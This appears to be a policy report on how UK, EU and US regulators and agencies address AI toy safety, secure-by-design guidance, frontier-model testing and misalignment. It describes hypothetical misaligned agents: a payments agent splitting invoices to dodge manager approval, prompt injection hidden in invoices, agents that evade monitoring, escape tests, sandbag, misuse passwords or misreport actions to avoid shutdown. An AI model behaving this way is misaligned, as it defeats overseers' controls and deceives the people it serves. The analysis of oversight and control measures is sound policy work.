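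These rules grew out of a voluntary code that too many manufacturers ignored. When the government made part of the code compulsory, the technology department kept control of the policy and gave enforcement to OPSS, which already dealt with manufacturers and importers of consumer goods. OPSS can order a company to stop selling a product or recall it, and can fine the company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can act against a doll with a guessable password without proving that the doll could injure anyone.

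For other risks, Great Britain still relies largely on the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 and specific rules for toys. The 2005 regulations don't mention cybersecurity or products that learn. Northern Ireland follows the EU's newer regulation under the post-Brexit arrangements, so the same toy must meet a more modern safety test in Belfast than in London.

The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers close this gap. They can make regulations to reduce product risks to people's health and safety, to animals or to property, and can put duties on online marketplaces. They can also follow changes in EU product law. But the act defines a product as a tangible item, so it is a better basis for rules on a toy's software than on a stand-alone chatbot. It also leaves nearly all the detailed rules to later regulations. J. Paul Wright of the UK-based campaign group Alliance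 4 Children complained to Giella in December 2026 that the government had powers to act on AI toys and hadn't used them.

### A bear that hurts nobody

Suppose an AI teddy bear chats with a five-year-old about birthday candles for twenty minutes, then explains how to strike a match. A parent overhears and takes the bear away, but the next day it discusses sex with an older child. An investigator finds that nobody hacked the bear and that none of its parts are broken.

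| Law | Match-lighting advice | Explicit sexual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Arguably a risk of injury | Probably outside the act |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Covered as a safety risk | Arguably covered as a risk to mental health |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation, from 2030 | Covered as a safety risk | Covered if it endangers mental health |
| UK General Product Safety Regulations 2005 | Arguably a safety risk | Doubtful |
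| EU and UK security rules for connected products | Not covered | Not covered |

The security rules don't help in either case, because a bear with perfect passwords and encryption could still have the same problems. The rules could apply to the Ropet pet, whose camera ignored a privacy setting. That toy may have broken the EU's privacy requirement even though no outsider gained access to it.

The bear may be a small case of misalignment. Its maker wanted a companion suitable for children, but the model had learned to be helpful to whoever was talking. Or the maker may have bought a cheap filter. A product-safety regulator can act on an unsafe design whichever explanation is correct.

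The regulator would still need a way to tell whether a repair had worked. The Alilo bunny failed again after its maker's review, and a test of short exchanges would have made Kumma look much safer than it was. A useful test would need long conversations, repeated many times and rerun whenever the company changed the model. None of the laws in the table specifies such a test.

### The Federal Trade Commission's route

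The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without deciding whether software is an article, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by most businesses, whatever they sell.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Curio's app told parents that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". But its rocket talked about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, so the FTC could ask whether the claim was true. According to Murray and colleagues, FoloToy made no similar promise on its website. It would therefore be harder to accuse FoloToy of deception, even though its bear behaved much worse.

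The FTC could instead call the sale of Kumma an unfair practice. It would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Parents can hardly avoid a failure that appears only after half an hour of chat. Substantial injury would be harder to show, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough.

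The FTC also enforces a children's privacy law that requires companies to get parental consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13. In September 2025 it used this law against Apitor, a robot toy maker whose app let a Chinese company collect children's locations. That month the agency also ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The order was for a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

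In 2026 the FTC began to investigate AI developers themselves. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). California has separately sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on another company in July.

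Consumer law is a poor fit for such an attack, because the victim may never have bought anything from the developer. The simplest case would be deception, if the developer had overstated its safeguards to customers. But a company could reduce the risk of a deception case by promising less, without making its models safer. An unfairness case wouldn't depend on promises, but the FTC would have to identify the injured consumers and show that they couldn't have protected themselves.

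Businesses have also long complained that "unfair" gives them too little warning of what the law requires. The FTC faced this objection when it used Section 5 to police data security. A federal appeals court allowed this in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham. In 2018 another court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" security without specifying what the company had to do. Anthropic has warned that the current investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models. If so, a consumer agency would be influencing model design even though Congress has set no standard for it.

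The FTC's remedies are limited. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't use another part of the act to go straight to court to recover consumers' money. The commission has also become more cautious about some AI cases. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews.

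Still, the FTC can act now. Its settlements often bind a company for 20 years and require regular outside assessments, and it could ask an AI developer to accept similar checks on its models. If the developer contested an order, the LabMD ruling means that the order would have to specify the tests. This is difficult for misalignment because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

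## Secure-by-design guidance and the United Kingdom's agencies

No British regulator checks a general-purpose AI model before a company releases it. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary security guidance and on tests that developers agree to. Some of that guidance has become a European standard. In 2026, British and allied cybersecurity agencies listed misaligned AI agents among the security risks that organisations should plan for.

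### From guidelines to a European standard

In November 2023, the NCSC and CISA published guidelines for companies that build AI systems. According to CISA (2023), 23 cybersecurity organisations signed them, including Germany's BSI and Italy's ACN. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed.

The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* follow the principle of "secure by design", meaning that makers build security in from the start rather than leaving it to users. Under the guidelines, a company that supplies an AI component should take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, because those customers usually can't inspect the component themselves. If the company can't remove a risk, it should warn them and explain how to use the component securely.

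The guidelines cover four stages:

- In design, the company trains its staff, works out the threats to the system and considers security when it chooses a model.
- In development, it checks its suppliers and documents its data, models and prompts.
- In deployment, it protects its infrastructure, plans for incidents and releases the system only after security tests.
- In operation, it monitors the system's inputs and behaviour, supplies updates and shares what it learns with others.

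The agencies left tests of safety and fairness out of scope.

In January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built on this advice in its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The code has 13 principles and adds a fifth phase, "end of life", in which companies securely delete old models and data. It separates requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". Because the code is voluntary, even the requirements apply only to companies that choose to follow it.

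The 2023 guidelines mostly addressed "providers", but DSIT's code assigns duties to three groups: developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy it; and data custodians, who control the data it uses. One company can be all three. Academics are exempt if they build systems only for research and never deploy them, and a company that only resells other firms' models is probably exempt too.

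DSIT had always planned to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI. In April 2025 ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes the specification as having 72 trackable provisions under the 13 principles. After a three-month approval procedure, ETSI adopted it as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

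| Document | Date | Structure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | November 2023 | Four stages | Advice |
| UK code | January 2025 | 13 principles in five phases | Voluntary code |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | April 2025 | Same as the UK code | Technical specification |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Same as the UK code | European standard |

The wording hardly changed after January 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) adds notes on how the roles relate to the EU's AI Act, which can class a developer as a "provider" and a system operator as a "deployer". A companion document explains how to check whether a system meets the standard.

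ETSI turned the British code into a European standard in less than a year, far less time than JTC 21 has spent on its delayed cybersecurity draft. But ETSI started from a finished text, and its requirements are more general. For example, developers must make a system withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard sets no minimum level of resistance. ETSI's standard also isn't the one the Commission requested for Article 15, so following it gives a company useful evidence of good practice but no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

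### Three principles applied to a payments agent

Suppose an energy company uses an AI agent to pay the contractors who repair its power lines. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, checks them against contracts and sends the money. A manager must approve any payment above £5,000, and approval usually takes three days. The developer trained the agent on old payment records and rewarded it for paying on time.

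An attacker might send an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay £4,900 into a new bank account. Even without an attacker, the agent might learn to avoid the three-day wait by splitting an £18,000 invoice into four payments of £4,500. That would be misalignment, because the company wanted both prompt payment and the manager's check, but the agent learned to pursue only prompt payment.

Under the UK code, the developer and the energy company must carry out threat modelling for the system. They could list everything the agent reads and everything it can change, then ask who might tamper with each item. Anyone can email an invoice, so the agent shouldn't treat an invoice's text as an instruction. They must also examine any new security risks when someone adds or changes a setting. The developer must tell the energy company about any threat it can't resolve.

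This analysis should catch the hidden instruction, but it would catch the split invoices only if somebody considered what the agent might do without an attacker. The 2023 guidelines cover this possibility by advising companies to consider what happens if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". DSIT dropped this phrase from its code, and the examples in the code's provision on threat modelling are all attacks. The code elsewhere requires systems to withstand unexpected inputs and system failure, but an agent that pays every invoice on time doesn't appear to have failed.

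The developer must prevent unauthorised access to sensitive training data and check the data for errors and malicious content. It must repeat the checks if it later revises the model using user feedback. For public data, the developer must record where the data came from and how it was used. The record should include the web address and date, so that the developer can tell whether a poisoning attack discovered later affected its model.

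These measures do little to restrain a misaligned agent. If the energy company's own clerks used to split invoices to avoid the wait, the old payment records would be genuine and pass every check for tampering. The documentation might still help an investigator find where the agent learned the habit.

**Limiting access.** Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and assess the risks of granting them. The energy company could let the agent pay existing contractors but not add bank accounts, which would block the attacker's payment. It could also cap unapproved payments to any one contractor at £10,000 a week. The agent could then send two payments of £4,500 but not a third, and somebody might notice the problem before the next week began.

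A cap works the same way whether an attacker or the agent's own training caused the payment. But the agent got around the £5,000 threshold, which was also a limit, because it applied to each payment and not to the whole invoice. The cap also has to be set somewhere the agent can't change it, such as in the bank's software. The 2023 guidelines recommend this kind of external safeguard for AI that can take actions.

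Monitoring could also help, since four equal payments to one contractor on the same morning would be easy to spot in a log. The code requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them for unexpected behaviour.

| Measure | Hidden instruction from an attacker | Invoices split by a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Should identify the risk | Helps only if the team looks beyond attackers |
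| Protecting training data | Doesn't help, because the attack comes after training | Doesn't help if the data is genuine |
| Limiting access | Blocks the payment | Limits the damage if the cap covers total spending |
| Analysing logs | May reveal the payment afterwards | May reveal the pattern afterwards |

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the NCSC, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

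Much of the advice extends the principle of limited access. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that other systems can tell which agent is acting. Its most powerful permissions should expire when a task ends. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents shouldn't be able to alter logs, and operators should be able to return an agent to an earlier version.

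One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the energy company's agent. An organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

The agencies also treat unintended behaviour as a security matter, even when no attacker is involved. They list "goal misalignment" among the risks and give the example of an agent that disables security updates because it was told to keep a system running and updates require a restart. They warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, hide vulnerabilities they have found, or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. In 2023, several of the same agencies had excluded safety tests from the scope of their guidelines.

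The advice on detecting misalignment is less convincing than the advice on containing it. For example, the agencies advise operators to compare an agent's current objectives with an approved list. The payments agent would pass this check, because its stated objective would still be to pay contractors on time. The agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

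A more promising recommendation from the agencies is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding accidents that arise from how parts of a system interact, even when no part has failed. An engineer lists the outcomes to avoid, maps who or what controls each process, and asks when each action would be unsafe. For the payments agent, one unsafe action is sending money without approval when the whole invoice exceeds £5,000. An engineer who wrote that down would see that a limit on individual payments wasn't enough. The agencies advise using the method for safety and security together.

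Yet the agencies also want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. This makes sense for permissions and logs, which security teams already handle. It could work badly for misalignment if those teams close an investigation because they find no intruder.

The guidance isn't binding, and many organisations will find it hard to restrict agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies acknowledge in their introduction that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence.

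### Why the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference.

In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said his department was addressing in other ways. It would also gain a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. Kyle argued that the change matched what the public expected of the institute.

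The timing suggested other motives for the renaming. Axios (2025) linked it to the Trump administration's move away from safety as a primary goal. That week, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute's original aims had included addressing the risk of humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI. The UK government announced the renaming on the same day as a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates.

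AI Now (2025), a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, saw the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI (the most capable models) for defence and national security. It warned that such models have security weaknesses of their own.

The UK government denied that it was changing course. In its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's letter also acknowledged that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

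The government's later actions support Kyle on loss of control. In October 2026 it asked the institute to help work out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents. But the critics were right that the remit had narrowed, because it now excluded bias. The institute would focus on a model that evades its operators but not on one that ranks women below equally qualified men, even though the second could be just as misaligned.

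### Who can do what in late 2026

The NCSC is the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. In its slides *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the NCSC describes itself as "not a policy department or a regulator". It can tell the energy company how to secure its payments agent, but it can't make the company follow the advice.

The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the UK's AI minister (Narayan, 2026). The institute tests models that developers agree to share. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, praises this work but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, that a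 company will disclose an incident, or that a company will act if the institute considers a model more dangerous than the company does.

Enforcement is the job of regulators with powers over particular sectors or types of harm.

| Body | What it can do about AI | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Advise, and help manage serious cyber incidents | Order a company to change or withdraw a system |
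| AI Security Institute | Test models that developers share, and publish research | Demand access to a model or block its release |
| Sector regulators, such as Ofgem for energy and OPSS for consumer products | Enforce existing laws in their own fields | Generally, set safety conditions for releasing a frontier model |

Ofgem oversees the cybersecurity of large electricity and gas companies. If an AI agent at one of them disabled security updates, as in the agencies' example, Ofgem could ask whether the company had protected its network properly. It would have much less reason to investigate split invoices, which don't threaten the energy supply. In either case, Ofgem's powers apply to the energy company, and the model's developer might be in another country.

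In his speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors to enforce them. The UK has the opposite problem with frontier AI, where it has the experts but has not given them a law to enforce.

Giving the institute such powers might lead developers to share less with it, since its testers could then block a release. The institute currently depends on their goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow louder. The case for legal powers is strongest where goodwill is least reliable, such as when a company wants to release a model that the institute thinks is unsafe.

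### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The committee found in November 2026 that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The government has come closest with proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore strengthening the bill and the wider rules to deal with AI risks, including loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". A cybersecurity law could therefore cover a danger that doesn't require an attacker. The government would also look at how companies could report near misses.

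Days later the government proposed a new clause. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier.

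Smith objected that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine such broad powers. She also argued that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and so must not discourage their developers. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Her objection about scrutiny is strong, but the figures are weaker evidence against this clause. The UK had no law on frontier models when those delays occurred, so other rules or commercial decisions probably caused them.

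Another drawback of regulating developers through their customers is that some models might not be covered. According to Smith, the law applies to a developer because an essential service relies on its model. It might therefore not apply to a model used only in toys or hiring software, or to one that a developer uses internally and hasn't released.

The committee wants broader legislation. It identified ten gaps, including weak controls on what developers do with models before release and the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a release. It suggested that the UK may also need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty could apply to misalignment without anyone having to classify it as a fault or an attack, though a court would still need a way to judge whether the developer had done enough. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK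 wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

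## CISA, Homeland Security and the testing of frontier models in the United States

The United States, like the United Kingdom, tests frontier models only if their developers agree. CISA plays a small part in the testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling. A centre in the Commerce Department runs unclassified tests. None of the three can stop a company from releasing a model.

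### What the law lets CISA do

The Future of Life Institute's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* lists the tasks that Congress gave the agency in 2018. CISA secures civilian federal networks and helps the victims of attacks. It also coordinates the national effort to protect critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking, and gives technical help to the companies that run it.

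Nothing on the list gives CISA power over AI developers. If an AI agent had a dangerous flaw, CISA could order civilian federal agencies to stop using it, much as the Department of Homeland Security made them remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, in 2017. But it couldn't order the developer to fix the agent. The threat of losing federal customers might persuade some developers to do so, but probably not those that sell mostly to private companies.

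CISA is also due to gain the power to demand information. A 2022 law requires many infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the requirement takes effect only once CISA issues a detailed rule. The agency was still finalising that rule in September, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. The duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident, so if an AI agent broke into a water company's network, the water company would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to.

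### Plans from 2023 and 2024

CISA published an AI roadmap in November 2023. The agency planned to use AI in its own work, help others secure AI systems, protect infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, cooperate with other agencies and countries, and train its staff. The roadmap mostly treated AI as another kind of software, with vulnerabilities to manage and makers who should follow secure-by-design principles. One objective, to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure, was broad enough to include risks from misaligned systems, but none of the objectives mentioned misalignment.

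A month earlier, President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI (Executive Order 14110) had required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to work with CISA to assess how AI could expose that sector to failures as well as attacks. It also required Homeland Security to write safety guidelines for infrastructure companies. The department's April 2024 guidelines covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. The last category could include a water company's AI agent that learned, without being attacked, to save electricity by letting the reservoir run low.

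In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It advised developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, align them with human-centred values and support independent assessments of the riskier ones. The advice on alignment came about 18 months before CISA and its allies listed goal misalignment as a security risk in their guidance on AI agents.

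Neither document remained policy for long. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including those on the board that had helped write the framework.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order mainly about AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software. The text barely differed from a draft that Politico had published in May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

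The order set a 30-day deadline for most of the defensive work. CISA had to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. CISA issued its directive on fixing vulnerabilities eight days after the order.

The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, a White House official. If four AI companies scan the same free program and each finds the same 50 flaws, the program's volunteers get 200 reports. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning, confirm the flaws and decide which to fix first. Companies join voluntarily, and some may hesitate. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model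 Framework* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that the order doesn't protect what they submit from public records requests or later enforcement.

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the process for frontier models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure a model's hacking ability, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA's director and others. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
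3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

According to Latham & Watkins, the 30 days end at the release to partners, not the public release. If a company planned to give a model to a few banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could start testing on 1 September, 61 days before the public got it. But the developer can refuse, because the order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

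The order lets the NSA both help set the threshold and decide which models reach it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu argues that nobody outside the process has the role or expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to publish criteria for trusted partners. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass published ones and adversaries could learn from them. Those reasons are much weaker for the criteria that decide which banks and utilities get a model first.

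Besides the benchmark, the government has withheld details of its testing framework. It met the August deadline but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. An NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

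### What a test of hacking skill leaves out

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework tests a model's ability to hack computer networks. The tests are a poor guide to how the model will behave when it has not been asked to hack.

Suppose two models each attempt 50 practice break-ins, and the first succeeds 40 times and the second five times. If the threshold is 30 successes, only the first is a covered frontier model. Both also do 1,000 ordinary office tasks. The first never exceeds its permissions, but in 60 tasks the second finds a colleague's password and uses it without asking. The government would be offered early access to the first model and might never see the second.

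Starting with the model that is better at hacking still makes sense, because it could do far more damage if it misbehaved or if criminals got hold of it. The more serious problem is that a skilled but misaligned model would get the same score as a skilled model that follows its instructions. It might even get a lower score, since a test of ability works only if the model tries its best. Government testers could notice misbehaviour during their 30 days, but the order doesn't require them to look for it.

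The order's section on crime has a similar limitation. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the main US hacking law requires intent, and that in many recent cases no person had asked the AI agent to break in anywhere.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

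The Commerce Department's testing centre is better placed to study misalignment. The Biden administration set it up within NIST in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to develop tests and guidance for advanced AI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four months after the United Kingdom took "safety" out of its own institute's name. The British institute kept working on loss of control, while the American centre moved towards industrial policy. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas as the spread of AI through the US economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre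 kept testing models, though. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and uses "SI" for the systems others call AI.

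NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate on its web page. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list doesn't include misalignment, although "such as" leaves room for it. The centre must also look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but only in systems from adversary countries. The mandate would therefore clearly cover a Chinese model that secretly copied a user's files, but if an American model did the same because of something it had learned in training, CAISSI would have to argue that this was a demonstrable risk to national security.

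The centre's researchers already go somewhat further than this. They have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and NIST has announced key practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Cheating on a test is often a form of misalignment, since the developer wanted the agent to solve the problem, not find the answer key. So the centre has some of the right expertise, but it has not been instructed to apply it to every frontier model and has no power to demand access.

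The White House has meanwhile taken more control of CAISSI. It planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

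On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal work on AI. This made the head of the intelligence agencies the government's "AI czar" and gave him a say over domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The other members named in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None came from CISA or Homeland Security. A week earlier, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would largely police themselves.

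### CISA after the cuts

CISA lost nearly 1,000 employees, nearly a third of its workforce, after Trump returned to office, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The administration then proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs and as much as $707 million, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*.

CISA never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. It also didn't get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, when other agencies did. Someone in the industry described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". Suzanne Spaulding, who ran the office that became CISA, told Axios that the agency should help make the government's plan rather than wait for orders. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, thought it no longer had enough experienced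 people to take part in that discussion.

These critics spoke before Trump signed the June order. Afterwards, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference that the agency appeared "all over that executive order", according to Cybersecurity Dive. He expected CISA to help developers secure their models, use AI to defend networks, and advise businesses and states.

The order gives CISA sole charge of only one task, issuing directives and providing other help to defenders, although Andersen is right that it mentions the agency often. CISA shares the design of the benchmark and the voluntary framework with the Treasury and the NSA. It is consulted on the clearinghouse, on grants for finding vulnerabilities, and on which models count as covered, but another body decides. The clearinghouse is CISA's clearest loss, because the agency previously had the central role in warning about exploitable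 flaws.

CISA's staffing may improve faster than its mandate. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Homeland Security secretary promised in June to refill about 600 jobs, and that by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. Even 600 recruits would replace only about three-fifths of those who left, and they would need time to learn the work. Some experts also doubt that CISA protected infrastructure effectively even before the cuts, so restoring the old headcount might not be enough.

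Congress is watching how CISA carries out its part of the order. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wants to know how the agency will turn early access to models into practical advice for infrastructure companies. He calls this "a central oversight question" in the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

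### Proposals for a larger federal role

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to make AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency for cyberthreats. The sector would include frontier models, their weights, data centres and chips. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that spread from one to another. The designation could give AI companies free security tools, threat intelligence and help after attacks. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects agencies to compete for the lead role, partly because the Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent in AI security.

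The proposed sector designation would be useful against spies who want to steal a model, but it wouldn't by itself let CISA tell a developer how to train or test one. The sector includes the systems that companies use to evaluate and align their models. CISA would protect those systems from attackers but leave it to the companies to determine whether they work.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want CAISSI to have the main role. They wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on 13 October that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* summarises their request for federal standards, more independent testing, and more money and experts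 for CAISSI.

According to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026), the senators want tests to cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, attempts to escape a test environment, and "other autonomous rule-breaking behavior". This would come close to making a named federal body responsible for misalignment. The senators would also open testing to universities and other outside evaluators. Companies currently choose their own evaluators. Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told Congress in September that OpenAI tightly controls who can test its unreleased models. Nondisclosure agreements also limit what METR can publish.

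In a second letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) on 17 November, the two senators focused on cyber defence. They proposed that NIST write standards for defensive AI agents, including protections against agents that exceed their instructions or hide what they have done, and that CISA help banks, hospitals and utilities adopt AI defences. This division is sensible because NIST already writes standards and CISA already works with those organisations. The senators also asked the task force for a plan that assigns responsibilities to each agency, although the executive order had assigned many of them five months earlier.

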